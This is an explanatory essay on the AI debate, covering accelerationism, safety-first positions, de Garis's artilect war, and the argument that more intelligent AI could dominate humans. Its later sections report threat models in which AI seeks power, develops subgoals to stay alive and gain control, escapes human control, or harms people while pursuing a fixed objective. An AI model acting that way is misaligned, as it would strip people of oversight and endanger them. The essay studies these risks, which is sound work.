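# Accelerationism, safety-first views of AI, and the argument that AI could become the dominant species

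## What the two sides want and how they came to disagree

In the debate over AI, accelerationism is the view that development should go as fast as possible. A safety-first position is any view that makes building more powerful AI conditional on safety. These positions range from careful development by the companies already building it to a ban on the most powerful systems. The two sides disagree about whether a laboratory that could build superintelligence next year should go ahead if nobody could say with confidence whether it would be safe. Accelerationists mostly say it should. People with a safety-first position say no, not yet, or only under certain conditions, and they differ widely on what those conditions are.

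Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many people in this debate prefer the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a system with general cognitive abilities roughly comparable to a person's, a lower and vaguer standard. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers or users intend. In the radio report *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, Kaste reduces the problem to whether people who build something smarter than themselves can keep it on their side. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which includes futures in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens.

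As of December 2026, no publicly known system is superintelligent, but AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. The question about next year is still hypothetical, but much less so than when most of the people below first answered it.

### From Nick Land to effective accelerationism

The word "accelerationism" is older than the AI dispute. Benjamin Noys, a critic of the movement, coined it to describe theorists who thought the way to escape capitalism was to intensify it. Their favourite text was *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari wondered whether the revolutionary path might be to go further into the market and "accelerate the process". In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) defines the movement as one that embraced technology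 and abstract thinking to break through to a postcapitalist future.

Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, explains accelerationism through feedback in his 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. A thermostat uses negative feedback, correcting any drift to hold a room at one temperature. Land argues that capitalism runs on positive feedback, with commerce and industry stimulating each other in a runaway loop that has no purpose beyond its own growth. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he writes. He adds that the loop leaves less and less time to think, so by the time institutions have decided what to do about it, it's too late to act. In 2013, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams had tried to develop a left-wing version that kept the technology but dropped capitalism. Land dismissed the attempt because he thought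 the two couldn't be separated.

Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* quotes Andy Beckett, a Guardian journalist, who wrote that accelerationists want technology and capitalism to speed up, some because they think people will be better off and others because they see no alternative. Land saw no alternative, while the movement that appeared in 2022 argued, roughly, that speed is good.

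In May of that year, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* records a mixed reception, with several users asking what it was and the political scientist Samo Burja complaining that accelerationism had become a buzzword. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. That July, Jezos published the movement's founding notes, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land describes a process that needs no help and has no purpose, but Jezos thinks people should help it along because he sees the growth of civilisation and intelligence as good.

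Beff's movement also had an opponent, which is where the name comes from. It plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good, and many of whose members rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity. In a Twitter conversation of March 2023, which survives as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff recalled that the founders had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety. When the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October, the emphasis moved again, towards the lives that AI could save. An accelerationist by then was usually someone who wanted AI built quickly and regulated lightly, and who might never have read a page of Land. (Noys also notes a separate current use of the word, by far-right extremists who hope to hasten social collapse through violence.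 It has nothing to do with the argument about AI.)

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Most people outside Silicon Valley first heard of this dispute in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then rehired him.

OpenAI's structure made it easy to see Sam Altman's removal as an ideological dispute. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised AGI for the benefit of all humanity. In 2019 it added a profit-making arm to pay for research, but left the nonprofit's board in control so that the mission would outrank investors' returns. Altman raised the money, and the board that removed him was responsible for protecting the mission. Prospect, a British magazine, described a conflict between "doomers" on the board, who believed that AI could destroy humanity, and the accelerationists who opposed them.

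The details of Altman's firing fit this account badly. The board's stated reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", a complaint about honesty (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The people involved also did not stay in their supposed camps. The Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 retells the episode in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao based on more than 300 interviews. In that account, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took concerns about Altman's management to the board, then was the first to sign the staff letter demanding his return. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, had told Altman by video call that he was fired, but he signed the letter too.

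More than 700 of about 770 employees signed that letter, which threatened a mass move to Microsoft. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, with a reshaped board, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg's. Murati's explanation, in June 2026, was that the company would probably have fallen apart without him, which is a reason to sign for someone with almost any view about AI.

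Safety did play an indirect part. In 2026, Murati testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk lost, but the case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original form, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Murati's account was right. Most likely, the directors stopped trusting Altman, and safety reviews were among the things they needed to trust him about. That would be different from voting on how fast to build superintelligence, but the episode made the split famous because so many people saw it as such a vote.

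### Six answers to the question

Some people would build the system even if it replaced us. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, and parts of e/acc come close to it. Beff writes that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared its own offshoots. Someone can be indifferent to what minds are made of without wanting people gone, and Beff attributes the posthuman outlook only to part of the movement. But people who hold that outlook no longer have the usual reason to hesitate before building such a system.

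Most accelerationists want AI to advance quickly because they think it will benefit people. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, puts Andreessen in this group, along with the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the investor Reid Hoffman, and says they worry about missing out on what AI could do for the world. They regard extinction as far-fetched, or as a danger that engineers can deal with as the technology develops, as they did with aircraft. On this view, delaying AI by a year also means that some people die who would have been saved by new medicines.

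Others would build superintelligence because they think somebody else will. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* calls them "warriors", referring chiefly to Americans who fear losing an arms race with China. A warrior can think superintelligence terribly dangerous and conclude for that reason that a rival mustn't have it first. The article suggests that some warriors are mainly after money, and objects that AI research is too international for any one country to win a monopoly.

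The heads of several leading laboratories say they would build cautiously. Kaste notes that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a public statement acknowledging a "risk of extinction from AI" and went on building. A commenter on the LessWrong essay summarized their reasoning as the view that AI is risky but will save us all if we get it right. Someone in the same discussion called this easily the most confusing argument for the general public. It makes more sense if one believes that superintelligence is coming anyway and that careful people should be the ones to build it, a view close to that of the warriors.

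Others want all AI developers to pause for a while. An open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) notes that Musk signed the letter and that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* reports a suggestion that Musk wanted the six months to catch up.

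The last group would forbid the laboratory from building it at all, because they think "uncertain safety" greatly understates the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in *TIME* in 2023 that pausing wasn't enough and that governments might have to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Part of the case, as NPR (2025) summarises it, is that the machine learning behind systems such as ChatGPT has made it harder to work out how to align them.

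### The critics who reject both camps

Others think the question itself is a distraction from what AI does to people now. They point to policing software that harms people of colour most, hiring systems that mark down women's résumés, and contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for low pay. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, the technology critic Molly White argues that effective altruists and effective accelerationists share the premise that AGI is just around the corner, and that this premise suits the industry. Biased algorithms and underpaid workers seem minor if AI might soon kill everyone or cure every disease.

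Müller and Spielkamp give the fullest version of this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European watchdog group AlgorithmWatch. They argue that both optimists and pessimists treat superintelligence as inevitable, which removes from politics the question of whether to build it. They also object to how longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, multiplies a small chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people. Even a 1% chance then outweighs any harm to people alive today, although the 1% is a guess and not an observed frequency. They say the method is also selective. Human rights abuses could erode democracy and wreck countries' ability to cooperate, leaving humanity unable to handle an existential threat. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, and say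 it gets much less attention because it is harder to model.

The point about arithmetic is a good one, and it also counts against accelerationists who multiply future benefits in the same way. The charge of determinism fits a company that says superintelligence is coming regardless, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to prevent superintelligence, which would be pointless if they thought it inevitable. The claim that existential risk is a convenient worry for business also applies only in some cases. Müller and Spielkamp reason that if AI stays controllable, profits are safe, and if it escapes control, profits no longer matter. A voluntary research programme on extinction may well cost a company little, but a ban would cost it its most valuable future product.

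White's objection to the shared premise has held up less well than her other criticisms. When she wrote, the prediction that AGI would arrive soon was much more speculative than it is today, when AI agents can finish a skilled programmer's day of work. The harms she lists remain, and they don't depend on AGI being far off.

### What two labels miss, and what they catch

The people in this debate form different alliances on different questions. The LessWrong essay sorts them into three groups: boosters, doomers and "realists", its name for those who worry most about powerful people misusing AI. Boosters and doomers agree, against the realists, that AGI is likely within a few years, but only the boosters think over-regulation is a bigger threat than under-regulation. The essay's best example is a public debate in 2023, in which LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell both argued that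 AI research poses no existential threat, but for nearly opposite reasons. LeCun expected great benefits and thought the dangers were technical problems that people could solve, while Mitchell doubted that AI could get powerful enough in the near term to threaten anyone's existence.

Even three groups are too few to describe the disagreement. Altman and Yudkowsky have both called AI an extinction risk, but they disagree, mostly about how hard the risk is to fix, and the labels "accelerationist" and "doomer" don't convey that. The word "safety" doesn't distinguish people's views any better. According to ITPro Today, it once meant things like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. By 2024, everyone claimed to support it but meant different things by it, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024).

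The two labels still describe a disagreement about who has to prove what. Accelerationists would go ahead unless someone has demonstrated a danger, while people with a safety-first position would wait until someone has demonstrated safety. So two people can agree on every fact about a new system, including how little anyone knows about it, and still give the laboratory opposite advice.

The two sides also disagree about how societies correct their mistakes. Beff argues that civilisation is too complex for any regulator to model, so open competition, with its many experiments and failures, will adapt better than control from above. Many safety-first people accept this for ordinary technology. But they argue that people can learn from a failure only if they are still in charge afterwards, and they aren't sure that would be true with superintelligence.

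## Hugo de Garis and the question of species dominance

Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, predicted by the late 1980s that world politics would come to center on whether humans stay in charge. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, an article for *AI Magazine*, de Garis (1989) asked "Who or what is to be the dominant species on this planet?" and called for a world conference to discuss the question. The dominant species, in this sense, is the kind of being whose choices determine what happens to the others, whatever those others want. Humans hold that position now, but he thought that within about two generations researchers would know how to build machines that could take it from them.

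De Garis worked on the idea for twenty years. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, a companion essay for a philosophy journal, de Garis (1990) divided people into the two camps that he used from then on. The fullest version is *The Artilect War*, a book he published in 2005 from an earlier draft (de Garis, 2001). In 2008 he condensed it into a short paper with the same title.

Throughout this period, de Garis worked professionally on building "artificial brains" in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China. In the draft, he describes himself as a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private, meaning, in his terms, that he warned people against the machines he wanted built.

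### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

An artilect (short for "artificial intellect") is a machine of godlike intelligence, trillions of trillions of times above the human level. A machine could be superintelligent and still fall far short of this. Cosmists want to build artilects, and Terrans want to prevent it. A Cosmist has to accept the risk that humanity will die out, but doesn't have to want that to happen.

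Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. Some hope this would prevent the conflict, since nobody would be left behind. De Garis calls the idea naive, because it would work only if everyone converted at the same rate. He also doubts that much of the original person would survive. He estimates that a grain of sugar has trillions of times the potential computing capacity of a human brain. If a mother added such a grain to her baby's brain, the child would use about a trillionth of its capacity for human thoughts, and Terrans would say that she had killed her baby.

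### The Cosmist case

De Garis lists six arguments for building artilects, but only some of them are reasons to do it. In the one he finds strongest, he argues that human affairs count for nothing on a cosmic scale, because a person lives about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars. An immortal artilect could explore that universe and come to understand it. In the draft he imagines an alien visiting Earth three billion years ago, when all life is bacteria, and altering their DNA so that they can never evolve into multicellular life. As a result, there will be no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. If that's a tragedy, he argues, then so is refusing to build artilects, even though the rise of larger creatures "was no picnic for the bacteria".

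The story is better than the argument around it. Being small and short-lived doesn't make a life worthless. If it did, an artilect the size of an asteroid would be worthless too, because it would still be tiny compared with the universe. Bacteria also survived in enormous numbers after animals arrived, so the story supports adding a new kind of being to the world, but not losing an old one. De Garis (2001) goes further in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, valuing one artilect at a trillion trillion trillion human beings. He doesn't explain the figure, but it looks a lot like the ratio of processing speeds in the same essay, so he seems to mistake processing speed for value.

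Two more of de Garis's arguments appeal to awe. He regards traditional religions as superstition but feels the craving behind them, and he thinks Cosmism could satisfy it without contradicting science. He also argues that building artilects would mean building gods, and that refusing would be "deicide". However, Terrans can't kill a god that never existed, only decline to create one. The appeal to awe is sincere and probably describes what drives some people accurately, but it gives nobody else a reason to share the risk.

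The remaining Cosmist arguments are that people will build artilects whether or not they should. One is that evolution made us curious, so we'll build them for the same reason Edmund Hillary climbed Everest. Another is that a rich and bored world will need a new goal. De Garis also imagined economic momentum building as conversational computers ("talkies"), household robots and teaching machines improved every year, until the industries behind them were too big to stop. Military momentum would be stronger still, because neither the United States nor China could let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. He calls the economic and military arguments "passive", since these pressures would operate even if no Cosmist ever argued for artilects.

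These are useful forecasts of where the pressure would come from, but something can be hard to stop and still be a bad idea. The forecasts also don't prove inevitability. Many countries ban the cloning of human babies, and scientists' curiosity hasn't overturned those bans. De Garis himself wavers, calling the rise of the artilect probably inevitable but saying in the same essay that he is raising the alarm so that humanity can stop it if it wants to.

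### The Terran case

The main Terran argument is that artilects might come to see people as pests, and would find it easy to exterminate them. People swat mosquitoes without thinking about how intricate they are, and an artilect might feel the same way about us. De Garis allows that artilects might instead respect humans as their parents, or find us so slow that they ignore us. But his Terrans insist that nobody can be certain, and that the only way to keep the risk at zero is never to build artilects.

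The Terran argument combines a modest prediction with the demanding value judgement that no risk is acceptable. That rule would forbid almost everything people do, although a Terran can reply that very few other things put everyone at risk at once.

The prediction rests on how de Garis expected engineers to work. They would generate many random designs, test them, keep the best, alter those slightly, and repeat until they had a design that worked but that nobody fully understood. An artilect could keep experimenting on itself in the same way. In the companion essay, de Garis argues that it might lose whatever sympathy for humans its makers had given it, and that Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, would not protect them.

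This Terran argument remains the most relevant. Engineers now mostly train networks on data instead of breeding them, but they still can't fully explain how the resulting systems work. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same complaint about machine learning.

Terrans also object that Cosmists gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it. This objection is about fairness, so it applies even if the risk is small. Cosmists have trouble answering it because most people wouldn't accept "the artilect will be worth more than you" as a reason to die. Unlike Cosmists, accelerationists who expect AI to cure diseases can reply that delay also harms people who never agreed to it.

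De Garis also lists as an argument the horror that Terrans would feel at seeing their children turn into something alien, but this is mostly a prediction about how people will react. Someone who shares the horror may also be making a value judgement that human life should go on in a recognisable form, and that judgement would need its own defence.

Finally, Terrans have to act while the machines still look harmless, because once artilects or advanced Cyborgs exist, they will be too intelligent to defeat. This prediction is reasonable, at least if artilects could improve quickly. De Garis concludes from it that Terrans will be forced to strike first, killing millions of Cosmists to save billions of people. But laws, treaties and laboratory inspections could also be introduced in the same period. De Garis himself discusses a worldwide ban or moratorium in the 1990 essay, and suggests that the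 need to enforce one would be a strong reason to set up a skeleton world government.

### Counting bits

The claim that artilects would be trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than people comes from a calculation in the 2008 paper. The human brain has about 100 billion (10¹¹) neurons, each with about 10,000 (10⁴) connections to others, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second. De Garis multiplies these to get 10¹⁶ bits a second for the whole brain.

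A handheld object contains about 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom stores one bit, a 0 or a 1, and can switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object can make 10³⁹ switches a second, which de Garis rounds up to 10⁴⁰. That is 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion, times the brain's rate of 10¹⁶. He puts the rate for an artilect the size of an asteroid at 10⁵², or 10³⁶ times the brain's. The *Building Gods* essay puts the asteroid's rate at 10⁵⁵, a thousand times higher, but the rest of the argument is the same.

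De Garis has calculated how often the parts of a machine could change state. A device that flipped its atoms at random would reach the same rate of 10⁴⁰ without thinking. He gives a good counterexample in the same paper, where he describes the best supercomputers of 2008 as close to the brain's rate yet far from intelligent by human standards. If a brain and a computer with similar rates can differ that much in intelligence, a rate 10²⁴ times higher doesn't imply an intelligence 10²⁴ times greater.

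Greater speed also helps less than one might expect. If a machine solves a puzzle by trying every combination of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work. Since 10²⁴ is about 80 doublings, a machine that is a trillion trillion times faster can handle only about 80 more choices in the same time. A clever method can handle far more, but that gain comes from the method rather than the speed.

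De Garis concedes that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence" and calls them prerequisites. He expected neuroscience to supply the rest, with molecular robots mapping the brain and engineers copying its principles. He reasoned that since evolution had already assembled molecules into intelligent beings, people could too. This is a decent argument that machines can be as intelligent as we are, but it doesn't show that they could be a trillion trillion times more intelligent, or explain what that would mean. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier identifies the missing step when he lists, among the beliefs of computing enthusiasts, the idea that Moore's law will accelerate gains in the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.

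De Garis's CAM-Brain Machine evolved small neural networks directly in its circuits. It did that one task as fast as 10,000 personal computers of its day. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, admired the machine in a profile called *Hugo de Garis*, but pointed out that users had to specify the exact output they wanted for each input, which doesn't suit tasks like learning to deal with other minds. According to an old version of Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis*, he promised in his 1990s papers to build a billion-neuron brain able to simulate a cat's by 2001, and no intelligent system seems to have come of it. Finney (1997) had already joked in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a mailing-list post about an early interview, that de Garis had "a ways to go before his machines take over".

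The forecast of one bit per atom by about 2020 also failed, at least for commercial products. In 2017 IBM researchers stored a bit on a single holmium atom, but they needed a specialised microscope and temperatures near absolute zero. The largest hard drives on sale in 2020 held about 10¹⁴ bits, roughly one ten-billionth of the 10²⁴ bits in his apple-sized store.

De Garis based the forecast on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. But the biggest drives of 2001 held about 10¹² bits, and reaching 10²⁴ takes 40 doublings. Even at one doubling a year, that would have taken until about 2041. To get there sooner, he also needed chips to change from flat to solid blocks of circuitry. Ordinary circuits release heat because they erase information as they work, and de Garis reports that blocks of them at molecular density would explode. He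 was counting on reversible computing, in which circuits never erase information, but chipmakers haven't adopted it on a large scale.

None of this removes the worry about dominance, because a machine might overtake people with far less than 10²⁴ times the brain's capacity. Today's AI agents still run on chips that constantly erase information.

### The audience votes

De Garis usually ended his talks with a vote. According to the 2008 paper, he asked whether humanity should build artilects even though very advanced ones might choose to exterminate us. He had expected about 10% of his listeners to say yes, but the votes split roughly evenly, sometimes 60/40 one way or the other.

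At first, de Garis suspected that people were answering at random because the ideas were new to them. He rewrote the talk to stress the Terran arguments and the horrors of a war, but the answers still split about evenly. He took this to mean that most people felt torn, as he did. He may be right, and members of the audience told him they felt that way, but random answers would also have split about evenly after both versions of the talk.

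He gives no number of voters and no list of audiences, and people who attend a brain builder's talks on godlike machines aren't a representative sample of the public. He also doesn't specify the size of the risk in his question, so a "yes" could come from someone ready to accept extinction or from someone who thought it very unlikely. The votes do show that building artilects appealed to more of his listeners than he had expected, but not how common that view is elsewhere.

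### The forecast of a war that kills billions

De Garis expects the conflict to build in stages. Robots get smarter every year, the public becomes alarmed, and political parties form around the three positions. Someone starts assassinating the heads of brain-building companies and burning down robot factories. The Terrans then seize control of a world government, which he thinks will probably exist by the middle of the century, and begin a purge. The Cosmists have anticipated this and are armed. Billions of people die, which he calls "gigadeath".

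The forecast death toll comes from a graph with four points: 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, 50 to 100 million in the Second World War, and "billions" in the artilect war. The last point is the forecast itself, so the trend is based on three wars.

A forecast based on de Garis's three wars depends heavily on the type of curve, the death tolls and the wars chosen. An exponential curve from the Napoleonic Wars through the Second World War, extended to 2090, gives about 4 billion deaths if the Second World War killed 50 million people. If it killed 100 million, the same curve gives about 17 billion, roughly twice the number of people now alive. A straight line through the same wars gives between 100 and 210 million. De Garis leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, which killed perhaps 20 million people, as many as he gives for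 the First World War. No war since 1945 has come near the scale of the Second World War. A graph of deaths in great wars also can't show whether there will be a war over AI.

De Garis's political scenario also has problems. If a world government existed, Terrans could ask it to ban artilects, as he had suggested in 1990. If none existed, war between states, each with Cosmists in its defence ministry, would be more likely than war between Terrans and Cosmists. He had found that most people feel strongly drawn to both sides. He thinks the even split will make the conflict more bitter, but people who can see the other side's point seem unlikely to join a war of extermination.

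Other researchers mostly rejected the scenario. Chris Malcolm (2000), in *Why robots won't rule the world*, said he was surprised that so many educated people took the idea of a machine takeover seriously. Knowledge (XXG)'s *Hugo de Garis*, a copy of an older Wikipedia article, quotes Malcolm dismissing the war as "entertaining science fiction horror stories". Television coverage probably didn't help de Garis's case. Moss (2000), in *Hugo de Garis*, describes a late-night documentary that surrounded him with nuclear explosions and human skulls.

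Goertzel's criticism in *Hugo de Garis* is more useful. He doubts that there will be another world war, and suspects that if one comes, it will be about religion, money or national pride. But he considers the dilemma "real and inescapable", and expects the dispute over AI to get mixed up with the older things people fight about.

### Which of his predictions about the debate came true

Goertzel's version is closer to what has happened so far, but de Garis also got a good deal right. The 2001 draft names the United States and China as the rivals whose defence ministries would push AI forward, and many of today's "warriors" cite that rivalry as a reason to move fast. His "talkies" and "teacherbots" resemble today's chatbots and AI tutors, though his household robots are still far off. He predicted that people would buy these machines because they were useful, and that the money would then make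 the technology harder to stop.

He also foresaw that some of the people building AI would be among those most frightened of it. He described himself as being in that position, and so are the chief executives who signed a statement about the risk of extinction and kept building. Beff's lack of allegiance to the "biological substrate" resembles the Cosmists' view.

In 2001 de Garis predicted that the artilect debate would be on everyone's mind within a few years, but it took about two decades to reach most people. The camps he described didn't form either. Most accelerationists promise that AI will be good for humans, a promise Cosmists don't make, and many people with a safety-first position would welcome superintelligence if somebody could make it safe. His labels were hard to apply to real people from the start. According to Wikipedia, he asked Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics professor,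 which side he was on. Warwick said he was against building artilects, and de Garis felt a shiver and thought of the early quarrels that led to the Russian civil war. But Warwick's research was about merging people with machines, which makes him a Cyborg in de Garis's own scheme.

The largest gap is alignment. Much of today's argument is about whether engineers can achieve it, and people's answers strongly influence how fast they want AI development to go. In the 1990 essay, de Garis accepts that people will build intelligent machines that stay obedient, but he doesn't count them as artilects, which he defines as beyond human control. This definition leaves only the choice between building godlike machines and forbidding them. It also means that he never had to show that a highly intelligent machine would escape control.

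## Whether greater intelligence leads to dominance

Others have tried to fill the gap that de Garis left with the dominant species argument, which holds that humans rule through intelligence and that more intelligent machines would therefore come to rule humans. It goes roughly like this:

1. Humans control the fate of gorillas through intelligence, not strength.
2. AI will surpass human intelligence.
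3. Where a more capable agent's goals conflict with a less capable one's, the more capable agent usually gets its way.
4. Nobody can yet reliably give such an AI goals that suit people.
5. So humans may lose control of their future.

The gorillas are only an example, and the argument would work without them if more capable agents do usually get their way. It doesn't require malice, since people have endangered gorillas mostly by farming, mining and hunting where they live. The conclusion is only that humans *may* lose control, because they could still keep it without a reliable method for doing so.

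### How Russell, Ngo, Carlsmith and Hinton put it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, calls this the gorilla problem. He told the journalist Danny Fortson that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", and that we shouldn't put ourselves in the same position with machines. Russell blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it finds the best way to achieve it. In his example, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and within weeks it gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more trials.

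Russell would instead build machines whose objective is to help humans but which start out unsure what that involves, so they have to ask questions and watch what people do. He therefore thinks the gorilla problem can be solved. When Fortson asked why a vastly superior machine would keep working for us, Russell replied that we shouldn't assume machines will treat us as we have treated other animals.

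In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this the "second species" argument and spells out a premise that the numbered version leaves vague, that the machines will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals. The premise matters because a very intelligent machine that only answered questions might be no rival to anyone. Ngo expects such agents because many kinds of training reward goal-directed behaviour, and because the goals a system learns will sometimes grow in scope. He claims only "a significant chance" of humans losing control if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it.

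The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written a very long version of the argument and a very short one. The short version, in a 2024 essay, has one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic" and treats it as an intuition pump, a comparison that helps people see why they might worry. He also notes that comparing AI to arriving aliens is weak in one respect, because we get to build the AI.

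For the long version, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises about the period up to 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
- People have strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
- Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways.
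- The problem grows until humanity has lost all its power.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe.

He gave each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The result was a 5% chance of catastrophe, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. Someone can find most of these steps fairly plausible and still think the whole chain unlikely. But the result is very sensitive to the two 40% guesses, about the difficulty of alignment and the problem growing to cover all of humanity. Changing both to 80% gives about 21%.

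Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, talks more about motives. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, Rogelberg (2025) quotes him telling a conference that smart AI systems will quickly develop two subgoals, "to stay alive" and "to get more control". In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Hinton described AI systems as new beings and warned that companies are racing to make them more intelligent while hardly anyone works on making them care about us.

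Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, replied that language models aren't beings but "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings. This is a fair objection to Hinton's choice of words, but the dominant species argument doesn't require machines to have experiences, just as a chess program doesn't need feelings to beat any human player.

### Whether humans rule through intelligence

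People clearly have more power over gorillas than gorillas have over people, but it's less clear why. The usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* lists several objections to this, including that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious sense. Organisms without brains can also greatly affect other species. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped cause a mass extinction by changing the atmosphere.

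For most of the history of life, intelligence has been a poor predictor of which species control the fate of others. A defender of the argument can reply that intelligence gives a species this kind of control only once it is enough for long-range planning and technology, and that only humans have reached that point. That's plausible, but it means the argument generalises from a single case.

Another objection is that human power comes from culture. No individual could invent a smartphone, or even a decent kayak, from scratch. People can make these things because they inherit what earlier generations worked out. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, a paper on cultural evolution, argues that fairly weak individual intelligence, applied by many people over generations, produces better adaptations than any single genius could. For example, bitter manioc is a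 root that contains cyanide, and long soaking and toasting make it edible. A clever individual who skipped some of this work because the food tasted fine could still be eating small amounts of cyanide, which nobody can taste but which do serious harm over the years.

Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, tested the relative importance of reasoning and sharing with a computer game. Students had 45 minutes to build a virtual totem pole by combining six basic resources into tools, and then combining the tools. Some worked alone, and others in groups of six whose members could see what the rest had made and how. Of the students who worked alone, 18% built a totem, compared with 87% of those in groups. The groups' average score was about eight times higher, and 70% of their members did at least as well as the best of the 60 students who worked alone.

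Derex and Boyd also had simple programs play the game by trying combinations at random. The programs did badly even when they could copy one another. A human working alone scored about twice as much as a program in a group of six, and humans in groups scored 15 times as much. Sharing therefore helped a lot, but mainly when the players could also reason. The experiment can't completely separate the effects of sharing and reasoning, because even the students working alone had grown up in a culture with axes and logs.

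All this suggests that premise 1 should attribute human power to intelligence and culture together. Humans dominate gorillas through civilisation, so a machine would have to outdo civilisation to dominate us, which is much harder than outdoing a professor. But AI systems can benefit from culture too. They train on an enormous share of what people have written, and developers can copy a trained system thousands of times, whereas training each new human expert takes decades. Ngo expects interactions among many AIs, including cultural learning, to be important in getting from human-level AI to superintelligence. The objection is most damaging to scenarios in which a single brilliant machine outwits everybody while confined to an isolated computer.

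### Whether AI will surpass human intelligence

Some critics doubt that "smarter than humans" means anything. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank minds on a single scale. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. By Kelly's reasoning humans wouldn't be smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans still dominate them. A machine could likewise dominate people without beating them at everything, but it would have to beat them at the things that confer control, which is why calculators threaten nobody despite being superhuman at arithmetic.

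AI has made some of its clearest progress in mathematics. Hinton told an audience in New York in May 2026 that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade. He was delighted that an AI had just solved a Paul Erdős problem using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply. He thinks the best AI could match Albert Einstein within about 20 years.

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, though. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton attributes the progress to a system's ability to invent its own conjectures, test them and learn from the failures, without new data from outside. Running a company or a government provides far less quick, certain feedback.

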